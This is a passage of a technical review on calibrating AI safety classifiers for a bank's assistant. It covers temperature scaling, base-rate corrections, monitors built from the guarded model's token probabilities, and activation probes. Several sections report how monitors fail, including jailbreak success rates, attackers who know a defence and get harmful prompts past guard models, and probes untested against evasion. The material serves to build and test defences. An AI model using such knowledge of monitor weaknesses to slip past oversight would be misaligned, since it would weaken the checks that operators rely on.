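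Their results also show why ECE alone is not enough. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%. But Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.69, compared with 0.50 for NemoGuard. A bank that skips human review when confidence is high would run a greater risk with Llama Guard 4.

In *UNIGUARD*, the most recent of these studies, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) test guards on unfamiliar kinds of input. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including prompts, conversations and logs of AI agents using tools, and used these to retrain the smallest Qwen3Guard. The training penalized the guard when its confidence exceeded its reliability across the versions of a case. It penalized too little confidence half as strongly, because a guard with low confidence can pass the case to a person.

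On three benchmarks whose formats or policies were new to the retrained guard, its average ECE was 7.9%, compared with 43.4% for the original guard. Without the confidence penalties, the retrained guard's ECE was between 25% and 38%, so the penalties account for much of the improvement. Retraining hardly changed the average ECE on ordinary prompts and replies. The method therefore seems most useful for a bank whose assistant will start to use tools or whose policies change often.

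These figures can't be combined into one ranking. Three of the studies measured the larger Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails and found fairly similar ECEs of 32.3%, 26.6% and 25.6%. But for the smallest Qwen3Guard on prompts from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 28.8%, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5%. The F1 scores also differ, at 66.1% and 78.8%. *Safety Reconstructed* used the guard's strict mode, and Pham and colleagues may have used another setting. If so, configuration can affect calibration more than the choice of guard does.

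### Temperature scaling

A bank that can't retrain its guard can still adjust the guard's scores. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides both logits by a number *T* before applying the softmax. This works like the temperature in ShieldGemma's formula, where a *T* of 2 raised the score for the reply about savings from 0.18 to 0.32. A *T* above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, which helps if the guard is overconfident, while a *T* below 1 moves them away from 0.5 and helps if it is underconfident. No score crosses 0.5, so the guard's verdicts stay the same.

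The bank chooses the value of *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled examples. It doesn't need the logits, because the formula in *Guarding the Meaning* shows that dividing the log-odds of the score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by *T* has the same effect as dividing the logits by *T*.

Pinneri and Louizos compared temperature scaling with their paraphrase training, and also used the two together. The table gives the ECE on BeaverTails. Some figures in the first column differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two sets of measurements.

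| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 28.7% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 25.6% | 17.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 4.7% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 8.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.4% | 32.2% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 48.4% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 23.7% |
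| Average | 27.4% | 20.1% | 24.3% | 13.5% |

Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE more than the training did, with much less computation. But it slightly worsened the smaller Granite Guardian, which needed little correction. For both original Llama Guards and for ShieldGemma, the best *T* was 5.0, the highest value in the results, so these guards may have needed an even stronger correction. ShieldGemma still would not have been a good guard, because its verdicts were right less than 48% of the time. A very high *T* would lower its ECE mainly by moving all its scores close to 0.5.

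How well temperature scaling works depends on the labelled examples used to choose *T*. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* chose each guard's *T* on XSTest, a 450-prompt benchmark, and applied it to all the other datasets. This lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. MD-Judge was one of the guards that had not been overconfident, so moving its scores towards 0.5 probably made it underconfident.

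Results on WildGuardMix improved when the researchers instead chose *T* on 100 examples from its training data. Llama Guard 3's ECE on replies, originally 11.1%, rose to 13.0% with the *T* from XSTest and fell to 8.6% with the *T* from WildGuardMix. The bank could collect 100 labelled conversations itself, but they would need to include enough harmful replies to be informative.

### Contextual and batch calibration

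Two other methods do without labels. Contextual calibration tries to measure the guard's bias towards one of the labels by giving it an input without content, such as a single space. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the label received for the blank input, *b*, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

*p*′(unsafe) = (*p*(unsafe)/*b*(unsafe)) / (*p*(unsafe)/*b*(unsafe) + *p*(safe)/*b*(safe))

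To correct for bias in its guard, the bank needs the guard's label probabilities and the ability to send it a blank input with the usual instructions. When both the prompt and the reply were a space, Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 73.1%. If the bank's guard had the same bias, correcting for it would raise the score for the reply about savings from 0.18 to 0.37. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% for the blank reply. Correcting for a bias of that size would raise the score to 0.95 and change the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

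A blank reply really is safe, so a guard that confidently labels it safe is right, but the method treats that confidence as a bias and corrects for it. The study's results fit this explanation. All six guards that gave the blank reply a probability above 75% of being safe became worse calibrated on replies, and MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. The researchers give a different reason, that a blank input can't represent the bias in long exchanges of prompts and replies. The method worked better for prompts, including jailbreaks, where it lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE from 59.6% to 35.0%. But it raised the average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard, which gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe.

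Batch calibration uses real inputs instead of a blank one. It averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled examples and uses these averages as *b* in the same formula. In effect, this assumes that the two labels should be about equally common. If the guard's average score on the bank's ordinary replies is 0.02, batch calibration would raise the score of the reply about savings from 0.18 to 0.91.

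Two of the study's datasets provide a natural test of that assumption. Exactly half of the SafeRLHF replies are harmful, and batch calibration made none of the nine guards worse on them. Only 16.5% of the WildGuardMix replies are harmful, and there it made seven of the nine guards worse. MD-Judge's ECE fell from 9.4% to 8.3% on SafeRLHF but rose from 7.7% to 22.9% on WildGuardMix. The researchers also suspect that unequal numbers of harmful and harmless items caused the failures. The method would be a poor choice for a bank's traffic, where harmful replies are far rarer than in either dataset.

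The next table counts the guards whose average ECE each method lowered in the study.

| Method | Needed in addition to the score | Improved on prompts | Improved on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | 4 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Contextual calibration | The guard's score for a blank input | 5 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Batch calibration | A batch of unlabelled examples | 0 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

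The researchers note that none of the three methods works on closed guard models whose logits are unavailable, although log probabilities for both labels would be enough.

### When harm is rare

Even a guard that is perfectly calibrated on one dataset can give misleading scores if harmful replies are rarer in use than in that dataset. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless replies, and that 9% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones score about 0.9. That gives 90 harmful and 10 harmless replies with this score, so on the benchmark a reply that scores 0.9 is harmful nine times in ten, as it should be.

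Now suppose the bank's assistant writes a million replies, of which one in a thousand is harmful. If the guard behaves in the same way, 90 of the 1,000 harmful replies will score about 0.9, and so will 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of these 10,080 replies, only 90 are harmful, which is about nine in a thousand rather than nine in ten.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. On a half-harmful benchmark, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that the reply is harmful. To get the odds in use, the bank multiplies this by the odds that any reply is harmful, here 1 to 999:

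(0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 999) ≈ 0.009

A reply's score on the benchmark's scale would have to exceed 0.999 for the reply to be more likely harmful than harmless. *Safety Reconstructed* converts LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability with a formula that holds only if harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

In the 2024 study's benchmarks, the share of harmful prompts is about 13% in ToxicChat, 31% in OpenAI's moderation set, and 100% in HarmBench. This difference alone could give a guard a different ECE on each benchmark. It also means a bank can't correct a published score without knowing the share of harmful items in the data behind it.

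The bank also needs to know how common harmful replies are in its own traffic, which is hard to estimate when the rate is near one in a thousand. If its staff label 10,000 randomly chosen replies, they should expect to find about ten harmful ones, but could easily find five or fifteen. The corrected probabilities would then be about half, or about one and a half times, what they should be.

The correction also assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless replies has changed, and that the guard scores each kind as it did on the benchmark. That is doubtful when a guard trained to recognise violence and hate speech is used to classify investment advice. The bank then has to recalibrate the guard on its own labelled replies.

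Measuring ECE on real traffic would not reveal much either. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a guard that labels every reply safe with 99.9% confidence has an ECE of zero and misses every harmful reply. The bank should therefore also examine calibration among the replies with high scores, where it makes its decisions.

### When good ranking is enough

The bank may not need probabilities. If its staff can review 200 replies a day, it can send them the 200 with the highest scores. If it wants to withhold at most 1% of harmless replies, it can use scores from its own traffic to set the threshold, whether that turns out to be 0.3 or 0.97. Both uses depend only on the order of the scores. All three adjustment methods preserve that order if the bank applies the same correction to every reply, so they would lead to the same decisions.

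This objection is correct for a single guard on stable traffic, and such a bank would do better to look for a guard that ranks replies well than for one with a low ECE. Setting a threshold for the false positive rate is also relatively easy because nearly all the replies are harmless, but estimating the false negative rate is harder because it requires a reasonable number of harmful ones.

The argument weakens when the traffic changes. Pham and colleagues used familiar data to set a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. On their three new benchmarks, the guard decided 73% to 78% of cases when trained with the confidence penalties, but only 34% to 42% when trained without them. The version trained without them was more accurate on the cases it decided, because it kept only the easiest ones, but it would have sent reviewers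 about three times as many cases as planned.

Temperature scaling could not have produced this improvement, because the threshold would have moved with the scores and the guard would have decided the same cases as before. The improvement came from training that made the guard's confidence more consistent across formats, so the experiment is better evidence for that kind of training than for a low ECE itself.

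The bank needs calibrated probabilities if it wants to choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, without first testing many thresholds on labelled traffic. If it considers showing a harmful reply 99 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, it should withhold any reply with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and the guard was calibrated on a benchmark where half the replies were harmful, a 1% chance corresponds to a score of about 0.91. A bank that treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.01 would withhold replies whose actual chance of being harmful was as low as about one in 100,000.

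The bank also needs probabilities if it combines scores from guards with different scales. Averaging the scores of an overconfident guard and a cautious one gives the overconfident guard more influence, whether or not it is more accurate.

Finally, calibrated scores would let the bank estimate how many harmful replies the guard misses, without labelling every reply. If a million replies pass the guard with an average probability of 0.0004, about 400 of them should be harmful. This use is the most demanding because it needs very low scores to be accurate. An average that was too low by 0.001 would barely affect the ECE, but about 1,400 of the replies would be harmful rather than 400.

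## Using the guarded model's own output probabilities as evidence

The guarded model's output probabilities can show how close it came to refusing. The bank can't get this information from the text alone, however well it calibrates its guard model. In 2026, several research teams tried to turn these probabilities into safety scores.

### Information in the tokens the model did not choose

Suppose a customer asks how to hide income from the tax authority, and the assistant's reply begins with "You". The model may have given "You" a probability of 55% and "I" a probability of 30%, and "I" would probably have led to "I can't help with that". The reply to a question about opening hours might also begin with "You", but with the probability of "I" at only 1%. These probabilities suggest that the model came close to refusing only the first request.

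In principle, the prompt and the reply so far determine the guarded model's output probabilities, but a guard model can't compute them without the guarded model's parameters. Seeing the probabilities at the positions already written gives the guard model partial information about how this specific model responds to the prompt.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* provides evidence that safety training creates the signal. Its first-token method, LADE, averaged 68.4% accuracy with the original Gemma-7B and 94.0% with the version Google trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. That training also taught the model to hold a conversation, so safety training may not account for the whole gain.

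The signal doesn't depend on the model actually refusing. LADE normally selects its most informative tokens using 253 harmful requests, of which its reference model, Llama-3-8B, refuses all but 19. When only those 19 were used, 88% of the selected tokens stayed the same, and LADE still caught 96.5% of harmful requests.

### Forecasting how a reply will end

Most guards judge the text that already exists. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead estimate the chance that a partial reply will turn out unsafe once the model has finished it. They define the risk after *k* tokens as

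*C*ₖ = *P*(*J*(*R*) = 1 | *x*, *S*ₖ)

where *x* is the prompt, *S*ₖ is the state of the reply after *k* tokens, *R* is the finished reply, and *J* is a judge that outputs 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. To estimate the risk, they let the guarded model finish the same partial reply 16 times and take the share of results that the judge calls unsafe. If the reply about savings begins "Yes, this fund is" and 4 of the 16 finished replies promise a guaranteed return, the estimated risk is 4/16, or 0.25.

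Generating 16 continuations for every customer would be far too slow, so Huang and colleagues trained a guard model, ProbGuard, to predict the result. For each position in the partial reply, ProbGuard takes the guarded model's 50 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one, and averages the tokens' embeddings *e* (the vectors that represent them at a model's input), weighted by those probabilities:

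*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ

In the earlier example, an ordinary guard would receive only the embedding of "should", while ProbGuard would receive a mixture of the embeddings of "should" (66.5%), "could" (24.5%) and "cannot" (9.0%). Because two models may split text into tokens differently, ProbGuard first converts each candidate into text and then into its own tokens. It does not need the guarded model's activations, so the same guard can work with several models.

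The bank could stop a reply as soon as the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. *LEMON* (2026), which introduces a monitor based on a model's attention values, explains that when a system stops a reply partway, the user has already received the tokens before the flag. The system withholds the flagged token and generates nothing after it, so a customer could be left with "Yes, this fund is a good". The bank could avoid this by holding back the first ten tokens until ProbGuard has scored them, but a flag later in the reply would still leave a fragment.

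Huang and colleagues also used a length of ten tokens to compare ProbGuard with 13 other methods, on three open-weight guarded models and three datasets. ProbGuard's average Brier score was 0.029, 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks replies during generation. Its average ECE was 3.7%, a reduction of 71.9%. They claim the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in one of them another method had a slightly lower ECE.

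These Brier scores aren't comparable with those in the previous section, because they measure the distance from an estimated risk instead of an actual outcome. For a partial reply with a true risk of 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 would score about zero here and 0.25 against the outcome. The estimated risks are also rough. On one dataset, estimates from 16 continuations typically differed by 0.07 from those based on 128. Squared, that is 0.005, about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score on the same data, so part of its error is probably noise in the targets.

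Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop replies to jailbreak prompts after ten tokens. Averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmful prompts, the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply fell from 45.8% to 0.75%. With Llama Guard 3, the best of the alternatives, it fell to 2.42%.

### How much the probabilities contribute

The calibration comparison favours ProbGuard, because most of the other guards were trained to judge the text they are given rather than to predict what follows. Given "Yes, this fund is a good place for your", Llama Guard 3 may correctly assign a low score because nothing harmful has appeared yet. If half the continuations are harmful, the comparison counts that low score as an error.

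A fairer test is to give a guard the same training but show it only the tokens that the guarded model chose. Huang and colleagues did this on one dataset, using replies from Qwen3-8B for training. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Guarded model | Qwen3Guard, streaming version | ProbGuard's training, chosen tokens only | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1151 | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.1919 | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
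| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0101 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

For Qwen3-8B, about 98% of the improvement over Qwen3Guard came from the training and 2% from the probabilities. The version without probabilities had a lower ECE for two of the three models. But adding the probabilities reduced the Brier score by about a fifth for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 11% for Qwen3-8B. They may therefore be most useful when the guard is used with a model whose replies were not in its training data.

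A bank without access to probabilities could still use the forecasting idea. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only guard called StreamGuard on similar targets, using four continuations from each of four models. They tested it on 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked where the harm began. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the replies by the end of the marked passage and missed 4.9% entirely. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard would have been a natural comparison for ProbGuard, but it is not among the 13 methods. The published results for the two guards measure different things, so they don't show whether StreamGuard or ProbGuard forecasts better.

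Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval, and used it to produce both the training targets and the test targets. If CalibEval wrongly labels a kind of reply as harmful, ProbGuard will learn the same mistake and score higher for it, while a guard that labels those replies correctly will score lower. On one dataset, CalibEval's labels matched the dataset's own for 94.3% of replies, whereas GPT-5's matched for 79.1%, and GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the replies labelled harmless. This supports using CalibEval for that dataset, but it also shows how much the meaning of "unsafe" depends on the judge. ProbGuard's low ECE means that its forecasts match CalibEval's verdicts, which may differ from a bank's. The jailbreak results are more independent because GPT-5 judged those replies.

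Most importantly for the bank, Huang and colleagues report no false positive rate for harmless requests. They trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful examples. When every request is harmful, a reply that starts to help usually turns out unsafe, so a guard could do well by detecting that the model has started to help. On ordinary banking questions, such a guard would block useful replies. ProbGuard may not have learned this shortcut, but the published tests can't rule it out. Kavumba and colleagues checked a related problem and found that StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of harmless replies in a benchmark whose harmless items share much of their wording with unsafe requests.

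### Comparing a request with known harmful ones

LADE classifies the request before the guarded model writes anything, so it can't assess the reply. For example, LADE should allow the harmless question "Should I move my savings into this fund?" even if the model then gives bad advice.

To prepare LADE, its developers gave Llama-3-8B a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that sound dangerous. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, they compared its average probability as the first token of the reply, *μ*, in the two sets:

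Δ(*v*) = |*μ*(*v*, harmful) − *μ*(*v*, harmless)|

LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest differences and matches them to the corresponding tokens of each guarded model. The guarded model then processes a reference set of harmful requests, and for each request LADE records the probabilities of those 500 tokens, rescaled to add up to one. A bank that uses a closed model would therefore have to send its provider a few hundred harmful requests before using LADE.

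For each new request, LADE reads the same 500 probabilities and blocks the request if their average distance to the five most similar harmful references is below a threshold. If LADE used three tokens instead of 500, a harmful reference might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A request with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would be 0.14 away, and one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would be 0.93 away. LADE uses no harmless references because harmful requests form a tight cluster, while harmless ones vary widely.

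Many hosted services return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, so the developers simulated this restriction on three open-weight models by setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero. They left the rest of the method unchanged.

| First tokens visible | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 2.3% |
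| All | 93.9% | 2.3% |

With the probabilities of only 20 tokens, LADE made the same decision as with the full distribution on 6,998 of 6,999 requests. This is strong evidence that LADE needs very few probabilities, though its developers did not test it on an actual closed model.

The harmless requests in this test were mostly general instructions, school mathematics and factual questions. On more sensitive topics, LADE with the full distribution flagged 0.4% to 6.3% of legal questions and 3.1% to 13.7% of medical ones across six guarded models. The highest rate was 28%, for Mistral-7B on harmless requests from a jailbreak benchmark.

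LADE's misses are a greater concern for a bank. The developers' five examples include requests for precise forecasts of gold prices and the property market, and for suggestions of luxury goods to buy as investments. They explain that safety training concentrates on explicit harms, so the first-token probabilities show no clear pattern for such requests. The guarded model's probabilities can help identify a harmful request only if training made the model more likely to refuse it, so they may contain little signal about bad financial advice at any level of access.

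LADE has an advantage against deliberate evasion. When attackers had full knowledge of each defence, LADE caught 24 of 50 harmful prompts, WildGuard caught 11, and three other guard models caught at most one each. The developers suggest that an attacker can fool a separate guard model more or less independently of the guarded model. To evade LADE, the attacker has to change the guarded model's probabilities and still get a harmful reply from that model.

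First-token probabilities seem much less useful for predicting whether the reply will be harmful. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested MULI, an earlier method based on the logits at the start of a reply. Across five benchmarks, MULI's average F1 was 54% for replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 49% for replies from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3Guard, without retraining, reached 62% and 55% from the text of the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply. Wang and colleagues' own method, also called ForeSight, uses activations and reached 73% and 77%. They had an interest in their method doing well, but they trained it and MULI on the same labelled replies. A harmful request can still end in a refusal, so a signal that identifies harmful requests may be a poor guide to whether the reply will be harmful.

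### Following refusal and compliance through a reply

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, looked at every position in the reply instead of only the first. They wrote one list of words and phrases typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", and another typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At each position *t*, they average the ten highest logits from each list and subtract one average from the other:

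*S*ₜ = *μ*(compliance) − *μ*(refusal)

If the averages are 9.0 for compliance and 7.5 for refusal, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means the model leans towards compliance, and a negative one means it leans towards refusal.

Park and colleagues computed the margin for 720 replies to jailbreak prompts, covering four open-weight models and three kinds of jailbreak. In failed attempts, the margin usually turned negative early, while in successful ones it did so late or never. Ranking attempts by when the margin first turned negative placed a random successful attempt above a random failed one 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a simple check for refusal keywords. But when they calculated this separately for each of the 12 combinations of model and jailbreak, the averages were 67.9% for the margin and 70.2% for the keywords. Much of the margin's apparent advantage therefore came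 from differences between the combinations.

The margin is available before the reply is finished, so Park and colleagues also used it to stop replies early. If the margin has not turned negative within the first five tokens, the system replaces the reply with a standard refusal. This cut the share of harmful replies from 39.6% to 13.1%.

The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions, but it stopped 46.0% of replies to harmless requests written in the same format as the jailbreaks. Presumably the margin can turn negative even when the model isn't about to refuse, since it only compares two hand-written lists. Park and colleagues reduced the 46.0% to 12.6% by also requiring a suspicious margin before the first token, but the share of harmful replies then fell only to 22.5%. They present the rule as a test of what the margin measures, not as a complete defence.

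### Why top-k logprobs suffice for one method and not the other

Park and colleagues also simulated restricted access and reached the opposite conclusion from LADE. With only the 20 most likely tokens visible at each position, about 2% to 3% of the listed tokens remained. The recomputed margin had almost no correlation with the original, and the two agreed on whether the model leaned towards compliance or refusal only 52% to 58% of the time. Even 200 visible tokens did not reliably restore the margin. They conclude that the measure needs the full logits, or at least the logprobs of the listed words.

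The main reason for the disagreement is that LADE uses probabilities and Park and colleagues use logits. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.0001 and drops out of the visible list, LADE replaces that probability with zero, which hardly changes the distance to the harmful references. Differences between logits, however, are differences between the logarithms of probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.0001 is −9.2 and that of 0.000001 is −13.8, so the logits of two very unlikely tokens can differ by 4.6. The margin gives such tokens the same weight as likely ones, but a top-k list leaves them out.

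The choice of tokens widens the gap. LADE selects tokens whose average probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests. A token can show a large difference only if it is fairly likely in one of the two groups, so the selected tokens tend to appear near the top of the list. Park and colleagues chose their words by meaning, whether or not the model was likely to use them. They also need these words' probabilities at every position, and "Sorry" is plausible at the start of a reply but unlikely in the middle of a sentence.

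The two tests also set different standards. LADE's developers checked whether its decisions stayed the same, while Park and colleagues checked whether they could reproduce the margin itself, which is harder. A different measure based on the same 20 tokens might still separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Whether top-k logprobs are enough for safety classification therefore depends on the method a bank plans to use.

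ProbGuard uses 50 tokens at each position. Huang and colleagues report no results with fewer, so how well it would work with fewer is still unknown. Because ProbGuard weights each token by its probability, losing the least likely ones should do little damage when the top few have most of the probability. The loss would matter more when the guarded model's probability is spread over many tokens.

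## Reading harmfulness from the guarded model's activations

The guarded model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so a classifier can skip the probabilities and use the activations themselves. The usual tool is a linear probe, which has one weight for every number in the activation vector. If *h* is the vector at some token, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is

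*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the products and the constant. The result is a logit, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a score between 0 and 1. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but in a small example with activations of 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, and a constant of −2, the logit is 1.0 and the score is 0.73.

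A linear probe on the guarded model is closely related to the label-token score. In most language models, each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so the difference between a guard's "unsafe" and "safe" logits is too. The label-token score is in effect a linear probe on the guard model's last layer. A probe on the guarded model applies the same arithmetic to the activations of the model writing the reply, and can use any of its layers.

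To train a probe, a developer runs the guarded model on labeled texts, records its activations, and fits the probe's weights to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The guarded model's parameters don't change.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the total for Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

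The assumed dimensions are wrong, though this hardly affects the comparison. The architecture printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), published for Google, shows that the model has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. With these dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, still some 12,000 times fewer than the small guard.

Reading harmfulness from the guarded model's activations adds very little computation because the model has to compute them anyway to write the reply. If a bank ran a second model just to obtain activations, it would add that model's entire computation.

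### From measuring instrument to safety monitor

Linear probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a probe to each layer of image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers because they measure the network at many points without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate on test images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

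A layer can't contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, but Alain and Bengio explain that deeper layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on probes, traces how researchers later turned this diagnostic tool into a safety monitor. It cites a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues and 2025 work on probes that detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied probes as a way to make its safeguards cheaper.

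Those safeguards took a lot of compute because they used separate language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had trained one guard model for prompts and another for replies. The training examples were generated by a language model from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. The system refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the guards, compared with 14% without them. But the guards added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real queries by 0.38 percentage points.

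Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested whether probes could replace such guards. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts for training, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Since a prompt has many tokens and the probe has to give one score, they tried three ways of combining them:

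- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens. If the dangerous part takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt, it contributes only 1% of the average.
- The exponential moving average (EMA) probe scores each token separately. At every token it averages the new score with the previous running average, and it takes the highest running average as the result. Token scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give running averages of 0.05, 0.48, 0.69 and 0.39, so the result is 0.69, however much harmless text follows.
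- The suffix probe appends a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses the activations at the end of that question.

The researchers compared the probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The EMA and suffix probes performed better than a classifier that needed 2% as much compute as the large model and worse than one that needed 9%. The mean probe performed worse than the smallest classifier, which needed 0.6%. Retraining only the large model's last layer worked about as well as a classifier that needed 25%. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the compute figures for the probes (0.1% for the EMA probe, for example) are illustrative rather than measured.

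They judged all these classifiers at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a classifier can rank items well overall and still perform poorly in that range. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), for example, a deployed classifier with 9 billion parameters had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, meaning it scored a random harmful item above a random harmless one 94% of the time. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, it caught only 30% of the harmful items.

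Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used probes as the first stage of a cascade, an arrangement in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a costlier one. The cost per harmless item is

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless items that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% of the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade costs 5.1% of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything. In their tests, the best cascades saved more than 90% of the cost without a significant loss of performance. Some even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the probe removed some of its false alarms.

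The study covered only prompts. The people who wrote its real jailbreak attempts were attacking other classifiers and didn't know about the probes, so the results don't show how well probes resist someone trying to get past them.

### Labels for whole exchanges, decisions at every token

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, extends the method to replies. Its classifiers assess the prompt together with the reply written so far. Its rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the training problem is the same for any kind of harm.

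Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to decide at every token. Suppose two replies from the bank's assistant begin "You can move the money by". The first goes on to explain an ordinary transfer, and the second explains how to hide the money from the tax authority. The training data labels the first exchange "harmless" and the second "harmful". Ordinary training applies an exchange's label to each of its tokens, so the probe minimizes its penalty on the shared opening by scoring it 0.5. But the opening is harmless, and a system that stopped the reply there would also block the ordinary transfer.

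ProbGuard's developers would consider 0.5 correct here, since they want the score to predict how the reply will end. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues want the score to stay low until harmful content appears, and they changed the training in two ways to achieve this.

First, they average the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the logits over a window prevents a single odd token from stopping a reply. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4, the token alone would score above 0.999. The average logit over all 16 is −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. Of the window lengths tested, about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window, because it needs only one stored number instead of the last 16.

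Second, they give more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest. The penalty for an exchange is

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

Here *y* is the exchange's label and ℓ is the negative log-likelihood at one position. The weights *w*ₜ are a softmax over the positions, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Anthropic trained with τ = 1.

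The table illustrates the effect with a three-position example. It compares this penalty with the ordinary one, which weights all positions equally.

| Exchange | Averaged logits | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a harmless opening | −4, −4, 3 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmful, but the probe never reacts | −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −4, −4, 3 | 1.03 | 3.04 |

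In the first row, the probe behaves as intended, giving low scores to the harmless opening and a high score once the harm appears. Equal weights penalise it heavily for the opening, while softmax weights barely penalise it because the opening's logits are so much lower. The probe still can't avoid the penalty by giving every token a low score, because when all the logits are equally low, as in the second row, all positions have the same weight and the full penalty applies.

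The third row shows the other advantage of the softmax weights, which roughly triple the penalty for a false alarm during a harmless reply because they concentrate on the position where it occurred. This matters because a single false alarm stops the reply, and the system can't reverse that decision later.

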